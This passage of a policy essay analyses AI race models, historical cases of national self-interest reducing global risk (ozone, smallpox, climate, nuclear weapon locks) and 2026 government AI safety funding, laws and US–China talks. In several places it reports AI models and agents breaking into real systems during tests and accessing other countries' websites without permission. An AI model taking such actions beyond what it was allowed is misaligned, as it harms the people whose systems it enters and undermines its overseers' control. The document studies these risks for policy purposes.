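Other researchers have modelled races with many steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that skip safety move faster and save money, but risk a setback that falls only on themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar rule. If both developers in its game are always safe, each earns 59 on average. One that skips safety against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster, so skipping safety earns more on average unless the risk of disaster is above about 51.5%. If developers must choose between always being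 safe and never being safe, mutual safety is the only equilibrium when the risk is above 92.1%. Between the two figures, mutual safety and mutual neglect of safety are both equilibria. In these models, however, a rival's mistakes don't harm a careful developer. A worldwide catastrophe would, so caution would protect it less.

### When shared fear can stop a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies developing AI, where a disaster would end both companies' gains. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any time and see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of it. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge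 does.

Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a company's profits by about 10%, a year of its rival's full-speed work lowers them by about 5%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by about 5% a year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by about 2.5% a year, so each loses about 2.5% a year in growth. If the yearly risk of disaster from being ahead of safety is constant and below 2.5%, it is too small to justify that loss, and lasting joint pacing cannot be an equilibrium.

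If its rival races anyway, a company that slows to half speed loses 5% a year. When the risk is above 5%, it is no longer an equilibrium for both companies to always race, because a company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 2.5% and 5%, the companies can end up either racing or pacing. Both would be better off pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to.

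Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the companies give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1% and 2%. National spending on safety research could therefore help end a race if both sides can use the results.

Secrecy can undermine pacing because a company that hides its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information could increase the danger, but the teams in their model could not respond to one another. When rivals can respond, seeing each other's progress can deter cheating.

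Pacing is also hardest for whichever state is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced AI, so a pause by the follower does not reduce it. The leader has to wait while its rival catches up, and if AI is already too far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing. An American government that was ahead would have to promise to let China catch up, which is much harder than promising to slow down together from a tie.

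The model also assumes that both sides know the true risk. In the example, a government that believed the risk was 1% a year would race, even if its rival believed it was 6%. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy a dangerous system.

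## What earlier global problems show about national self-interest

In the previous section, a large country could justify paying to prevent a catastrophe by counting only the benefits to its own citizens. Governments have faced real choices of this kind over the ozone layer, smallpox, climate change and nuclear weapons. In some cases, national self-interest led them to take action that protected the whole world, but in others they mostly protected their own countries.

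### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States, which accounted for nearly half the world's CFC use, acted before there was a treaty. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFC propellants for all but essential uses.

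In 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its ban on CFC aerosols. Their doing so would have cost Americans almost nothing more. European governments refused. Britain was especially reluctant because Imperial Chemical Industries was one of the world's largest CFC producers and CFC exports earned the country foreign currency.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the effects of acting alone with those of a treaty. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports its estimates, with money in 1985 dollars:

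| | No controls | United States acts alone | International treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country acted, which was enough to justify acting alone. But because other countries' emissions were growing, acting alone would only have delayed the damage to the ozone layer, and preventing it required a treaty.

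The benefits are uncertain because they include skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165. Sunstein argues that officials' perceptions of the costs and benefits were what mattered. A similar study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration in favour of strict controls. Self-interest explains the earlier decisions less well. In 1982, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable.

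The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. Developing countries were less willing to pay, since they had caused little of the problem. They got ten extra years and access to a fund that initially held $400 million.

The treaty also banned members from importing CFCs from non-members. Without this ban, a factory could have moved to a non-member country and kept selling to its old customers, as the American producer DuPont had warned. The ban also meant that countries outside the treaty lost export markets. Sunstein notes that he gives such enforcement less weight than the economist Scott Barrett does. The two explanations are compatible, since the health benefits explain why the United States wanted a treaty, while trade measures and aid help explain why almost every country joined.

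Global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95% by the time Sunstein wrote, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s. Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

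### Smallpox

A country that eliminated smallpox at home still had to guard against infected travellers while the disease survived elsewhere. It got the full savings only once every country had eliminated the disease.

These savings far exceeded the cost. The Center for Global Development puts the cost of the campaign at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. International donors provided $98 million, and the countries where smallpox was still spreading provided $200 million. The United States saves its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate people or treat the disease. Industrial countries save about $350 million a year in vaccination costs alone, according to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, so they recover the entire donor contribution in about 15 weeks. Developing countries gained far more in lives saved, with an estimated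 1.5 million deaths avoided each year.

Even so, the campaign struggled to raise money and could have failed. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that the global benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. He argues that, in theory, neither eradication nor aid to countries that could not manage it alone should have been vulnerable to free riding. Raising money may have been hard partly because the return is much easier to see in hindsight. When the head of the World Health Organization proposed eradication in 1953, several countries objected that it was not technically feasible.

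Poorer countries needed help partly because smallpox was not always their most urgent problem. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that in Ethiopia smallpox circulated in a mild form, while famine was a much greater threat. More generally, *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* explains that eliminating a disease may not be worthwhile for the last country that has it, even when the world as a whole would gain. Other countries then have to pay that country or put pressure on it.

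The help did not have to be expensive. Donors supplied vaccines and equipment, while local health workers did most of the work. Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, said most affected countries spent little more on eradication than they had already been spending on control (quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*). The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their rivalry. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine.

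The last natural case of the more dangerous form of smallpox occurred in 1975, and the last natural case of any form was in Somalia in 1977. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it made people visibly ill, had no animal host and could be stopped with an effective vaccine. *The cost of disease eradication* contrasts it with bovine tuberculosis, which often causes no obvious illness and can live in several kinds of wild animal. The United States spent $450 million over 50 years to clear bovine tuberculosis from many of its herds, more than the world spent on eradicating smallpox.

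### Climate change and clean air

Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet. It also releases soot and sulphur dioxide, which harm people nearby. A country that burns less coal therefore gets cleaner air even if no other country cuts its emissions. That cleaner air is a national private benefit in the strict sense.

Countries can benefit greatly from their own efforts to reduce a global problem. In *How Much Carbon Pricing Is in Countries' Own Interests?* (2014), the economists Ian Parry, Chandara Veung and Dirk Heine estimated that an average charge of $57.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide would serve the 20 highest-emitting countries' own interests, even without counting any climate benefits, mainly because cleaner air would save lives. But charges at that level would cut those countries' emissions by only 13.5%, so most of the problem would remain even if every government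 pursued its own interest perfectly.

The case for these charges also weakens if a government can clean the air in another way. Suppose closing a coal plant would cost £40 million a year and prevent £50 million of local health damage. Local benefits alone would justify closing it if there were no alternative. But suppose a filter would prevent £45 million of that damage for £10 million. Once the government installs the filter, closing the plant would still cost £40 million but prevent only another £5 million of local damage. Local benefits would no longer justify closing the plant, which would still emit almost as much carbon dioxide as before.

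Bo Zheng and colleagues (2018) estimated that China cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 62% between 2010 and 2017, largely through pollution controls on power plants and factories. Its carbon dioxide emissions rose by 16% over the same period.

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990, despite international climate agreements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for industrial countries but none for China or India. The United States never ratified it. According to Sunstein, prominent studies suggested that the country would lose more than it gained even if every party complied. Britain, which had resisted controls on CFCs, became a leading supporter of controls on greenhouse gases. Sunstein takes such reversals as evidence that governments respond to their interests in each case and are not simply more or less committed to the environment.

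National policy has still helped other countries by making it cheaper to cut emissions. German subsidies created a market for solar panels, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the price fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. A government elsewhere can now cut emissions for much less than during the Kyoto negotiations, whatever its reasons for doing so.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. The National Security Archive quotes American officials who worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President John F. Kennedy questioned whether the arrangements gave the United States the control over its weapons that U.S. law required.

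The solution was the permissive action link, which unlocks a weapon only when someone enters the right code. The first versions for missiles and many bombs were electromechanical. Some other bombs got a simpler combination lock covering the socket for the arming plug.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces held. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner thought the locks would help stop a disturbed individual and deter troops from using a weapon without orders. They were not certain to stop a foreign power from using a stolen weapon. He called the cost relatively small. The option Kennedy chose appears to have cost $23.4 million, though the cost table is hard to read in the surviving copy.

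The United States therefore had enough domestic reason to install the locks, and every country gained from a lower chance of accidental nuclear war. But some of that gain may have been lost, because the locks also made it easier to resume shipments of nuclear weapons to Europe, which Kennedy had halted until there were plans to fit locks. As with the targeting software discussed earlier, a safety measure can lead a military to use more of what it makes safer.

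The United States shared the basic designs of its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union, to protect itself from an accidental Soviet launch, and publicised the idea, neither of which needed a treaty. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech in December 1962.

It is unclear how much the sharing achieved. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, writes that early Soviet weapons had no comparable devices, which came "much later". Neither side could easily check whether the other was using its locks properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros. The Air Force denied this.

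Other dangers required agreement because they arose when American and Soviet forces met, and neither side could remove them just by better securing its own weapons. *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* gives the example of a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which followed a series of dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships.

### Do domestic rules become international ones?

Blomquist and colleagues argue that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began at the national or regional level and later became international. They suggest that AI safety could follow the same path. Their evidence is thin, since they cite only a history of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for nuclear power and one book about social legislation for both aviation and food.

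Food safety fits their account fairly well. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA on a way to keep astronauts' food safe by checking each risky step of production instead of only testing the finished product. The UN-backed body that sets food standards adopted guidelines for this method in 1993, and many governments now require it. Countries that wanted to export food had a commercial reason to adopt it.

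The nuclear history is more mixed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute became a model for a worldwide association, but it took the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 to bring that association about in 1989. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already begun a programme of safety standards in 1974.

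In aviation, international rules sometimes came before national ones. A convention signed in Paris in 1919 included rules for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, but the American federal government did neither until 1926. National power mattered more for enforcement. In 1992 the United States began checking whether other countries' regulators met international standards, and it restricted airlines from countries that failed. The UN's aviation agency later introduced its own audits.

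All three examples are also successes, so they cannot show how often domestic rules fail to spread or how long they take to spread. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972, but countries did not agree on a treaty to restrict it worldwide until 2001. A 29-year delay in regulating AI worldwide would be a serious problem. Domestic rules can give other countries a tested model, but in these cases trade, a major accident or pressure from a powerful state usually helped them spread.

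### Which conditions AI meets

The cases suggest that national self-interest does most to reduce global risk when a cheap remedy exists, other countries can see who is using it, and using it at home also reduces the danger abroad. Some AI safety measures meet these conditions much better than others.

| Measure | Is there a known remedy? | Is it cheap? | Can other countries check? | Does it reduce the shared danger? |
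|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes, from air samples | Yes |
| Eradicating smallpox | Yes | Yes | Yes, by looking for cases | Yes |
| Filters on coal plants | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Hardly, for climate change |
| Locks on nuclear weapons | Partly | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Patching widely used software | Yes | Usually | Partly | Yes, for that flaw |
| Containing AI agents during tests | Partly | Usually | Hardly | Yes |
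| Keeping control of much more capable AI | Not yet | Unknown | Hardly | Yes, if developers everywhere use it |
| Slowing frontier development | Yes, to gain time | No | Not reliably | Only if the leading developers take part |

The locks on American nuclear weapons show that a state will sometimes act even when nobody can check what its rival is doing, since Kennedy wanted those weapons under control whether or not Soviet weapons were. Verification matters much more when a state will act only if others do too, as with slowing AI development. Air samples can reveal a secret CFC factory, but there is no comparable way to detect what a developer is training inside a data centre.

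Containing AI agents is probably the closest match to the locks. A developer whose agents break into other companies' systems faces lawsuits and angry governments, so it has its own reasons to prevent break-ins, which also protects potential victims abroad. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the locks as a precedent for helping a rival make its AI safer. Like Bucknall and colleagues, it warns that such help could make the rival more capable, and it suggests risk management protocols and incident reporting as safer subjects. It also argues that experts from the two countries need to build relationships before an urgent problem arises.

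Like putting a filter on a coal plant, hardening a country's own networks can weaken the country's reason to deal with the source of the danger.

Research on controlling much more capable AI does not meet the first condition. DuPont could develop substitutes for CFCs because chemists knew what a substitute had to do and could test whether it worked. Researchers do not yet have a reliable method for controlling a much more capable AI system, and they may not be able to test one safely before such a system exists. A government can't estimate the cost of a remedy that nobody has found, so it has no equivalent of the EPA's $21 billion cost estimate to weigh against the benefits.

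## What governments have funded and agreed on AI safety

Governments have had to set AI safety budgets before anyone can say what it would cost to keep control of much more capable AI. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, but its public testing centre gets about an eighth as much money as Britain's.

### The four main public bodies

The American centre, CAISI, changed its name in autumn 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed laboratories that began work in early 2025.

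| | Britain: AISI | United States: CAISSI | EU: AI Office | China: the Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | No separate figure for safety | None published |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very few; no reliable figure | Over 125 in 2025, many not on safety | Staff of member institutions |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | None |
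| Published work | Test results, research and free software | Model evaluations, until mid-2026 | Code of practice and guidance | Little under its own name |

Based on reported budgets, Britain spends nearly £1 per resident on its institute, AISI, and the United States spends about 3 cents per resident on its own. The British budget figure comes from *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint that calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind. The American figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación.

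The early theory of alliances predicted the opposite, with the largest country paying a disproportionate share. One likely reason is that AISI's skills get British officials access to American models, while American officials can already put pressure on the developers directly. Institute budgets also leave out a lot of American safety work, including companies' own work and what the Pentagon and the NSA spend on testing. No published budget separates that spending from the cost of adopting AI.

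Even so, $10 million is very little by the standard of national self-interest. At the official American value of a life, the centre would justify its budget if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 2 in a billion.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI is a directorate of a government department and relies on companies' cooperation. China's binding rules come from other agencies, mainly its internet regulator, which requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment focused on their content.

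### What the new names changed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. But it kept working on loss of control, and within six months it was running a large grant programme on the subject.

The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models and resist foreign regulation of American technology. It still tested American models. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the institute signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and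 gives Anthropic's Mythos as a probable reason for the government's new interest.

NIST, the centre's parent agency, then removed "Safety" from the name of its consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) lists six new task groups. One covers chemical and biological security, and none is specifically about loss of control.

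Instability at the American centre has probably mattered more than the names. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could now influence the centre's findings, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money.

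The US government may be doing more in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials were developing secret safety measures with companies, and that lawmakers had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". These measures could protect Americans, but foreign testers can't learn from them because they are secret.

### Where the British money goes

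Britain publishes enough detail to roughly sort its funding. In October 2026, shortly before the annual budget, it announced the package below. The amounts come from Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

| Item | Amount | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Britain and other countries |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Britain and other countries |
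| Centre for finding vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million | Mostly Britain |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Mostly Britain |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Mostly Britain |

The last three items come to £195 million, or 47% of the £415 million total. The other 53% funds joint products, and the government has not said how much of that goes to warnings for British officials, to published research and to work on loss of control. Even if AISI spent half of its new money on loss of control, that would be only about 14% of the package.

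The totals are also hard to reconcile. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says the budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It doesn't mention biosecurity, so the £500 million may overlap with only part of the October package.

### Grants for alignment research

Public money clearly meant to address loss of control over AI is easier to find in research grants. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and was supporting about 60 projects in eight countries. If the whole fund went to these projects, the average grant would be about £450,000.

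Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on safe machine learning from 2023, funded partly by private donations. The EU's AI Office sought about €9 million worth of outside help with assessing models on six subjects, including loss of control.

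These sums are tiny compared with the billions that a large state could justify spending for its own citizens. They also pay for different things, from proving theorems to building tests, so adding them up would not give a meaningful total for "alignment". But the Alignment Project funds researchers abroad, which a government would have little reason to do if it only wanted to protect its own networks.

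### Joint tests by the institutes

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

For the first joint test, British, American and Singaporean staff ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Small differences in setup changed the scores, so governments could not simply accept one another's results.

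A second exercise, in early 2025, tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy. The safeguards were less reliable in some languages than in others, and the AI systems that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. Kenya got a test in a language its citizens use, and all the other members could use the methods.

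The third exercise, later that year, covered AI agents that might leak private information, assist fraud or carry out cyber attacks. Results again depended on settings, such as how many attempts an agent got. The testers also found that they had to read the record of what an agent did, because its final score might not show why it failed.

All three exercises produced shared knowledge, mostly about how to test. None directly tested whether people could lose control of a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving such a network much more power, through a treaty under which institutes would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing and could pause its development. No government has given its institute that authority over foreign developers. The science may not support it yet either, since AISI has said that its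 tests can't certify a model as safe.

### Binding laws and a voluntary accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, but two of its largest states have passed their own. California's took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, including incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control.

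These companies must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. A violation can cost up to $1 million. However, under the law, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified on that ground.

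New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar publication duties, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Foreign governments can read what the companies publish, but incident reports go to state officials and may stay confidential. The Trump administration opposes much state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court.

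Trump has preferred promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 he signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord goes further than California's law by calling for an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it. Days later, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy, with a mandate to maintain American leadership.

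### The US–China channel and dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange was due "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026".

Both countries have selfish reasons to want the channel. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, warning China immediately would make retaliation less likely, which would benefit the United States even if China never sent a warning in return.

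In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent getting into another country's websites without permission. The new state laws require companies to report incidents, but the reports do not go to the federal officials who would have to warn China.

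On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

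Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the governments may count that as the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or a working channel by the start of December. The main result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds much broader than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but in the same interview Bessent limited it to "major" military operations. Human involvement could also mean anything from planning an attack to pressing an approval button.

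Earlier that week the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship could support. He still thought talks could help each side understand the risks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

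### Producers, middle powers and importers

A country's position in the AI industry affects both what it gains from safety work and what it can ask of others.

| Group | Main gains | Main leverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large producers, such as the United States and China | Reliable military systems and early warning of what their own models can do | Authority over developers and access to their technology | Fear of falling behind a rival |
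| Middle powers, such as Britain, Singapore and the EU | Early access, expertise and a say in the rules | Skilled testers, neutral venues, large markets or parts of the chip supply chain | Little power to stop development elsewhere |
| Importers, such as Kenya and Australia | Safer products and fewer attacks from abroad | Purchasing rules and votes in international bodies | Dependence on foreign models and foreign warnings |

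Countries that produce AI models have the most direct leverage. When the American government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, customers everywhere could no longer use them. The British and Kenyan governments could not have imposed such a restriction.

Middle powers have to offer something that producers want. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. The EU has its large market, the source of the Brussels effect. Britain offers AISI's expertise, and in November Prime Minister Andy Burnham extended that offer to other countries. Britain also provides nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the *International AI Safety Report*, so the British public is helping to pay for advice that foreign governments can use for free. The report lists China,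 Kenya and Rwanda, but not the United States, among the governments and organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel.

Countries that import AI often want different things from safety policy. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety to fair access to computing power and data, and to "responsible openness" of models. A poor country may reasonably fear losing access to AI more than it fears a model it doesn't use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but a hacker can still attack a hospital there with a model the hospital has never bought. Australia is richer and has its own safety institute, but it still learned of the Medicare breach months late.

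### What explains the pattern?

Recent incidents may partly explain the timing of Britain's October funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* emphasised that the announcement came after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into real systems during tests. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Officials must have spent months preparing the budget, so the PHP scare came too late to explain it, but the earlier break-ins could have influenced it.

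The United States experienced the same incidents, and its developers caused several of them. But its centre was still getting only $10 million a year in late November, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Incidents alone therefore don't explain the difference.

Commercial interest fits American policy better. The government has told its standards bodies to promote American technology, and the accord imposes no enforceable costs on the companies that signed it. But these companies sometimes want more government involvement. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, perhaps because a respected public test would reassure customers or prevent stricter rules. British policy also has a commercial side, since OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing to the biosecurity lab in credits for their own models.

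Electoral motives are harder to separate from other motives, because a politician who responds to public concern about AI may also share it. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, when AI incidents were in the news. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

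The best evidence that Britain is sincerely concerned about global risk is that it funded work on loss of control, including work by foreign researchers, before the 2026 incidents. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, continued to raise the subject in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), warning that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, while stressing their uncertainty. Britain may instead have wanted influence, because funding foreign researchers also builds a network around a British institute.

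Burnham wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. Its first principle is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. But according to AISI's letter, current safety techniques have "significant limitations". Signing would commit a government to little unless the compact required something specific, such as a pause when a model fails an agreed test.

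Future decisions could help distinguish these motives. If incidents are driving policy, spending should rise after a breach and fall as news coverage fades. If elections are driving it, governments should focus on visible harms and announce measures shortly before people vote. If a government is protecting its industry, it should resist any rule that costs its own developers more than their foreign competitors. Concern for global risk would be the most convincing explanation if a government kept paying for research that rivals could use, published a test that embarrassed one of its own companies, or delayed a profitable model mainly to protect people abroad. Private discussions may reveal motives that budgets do not, though they are easier to fake.
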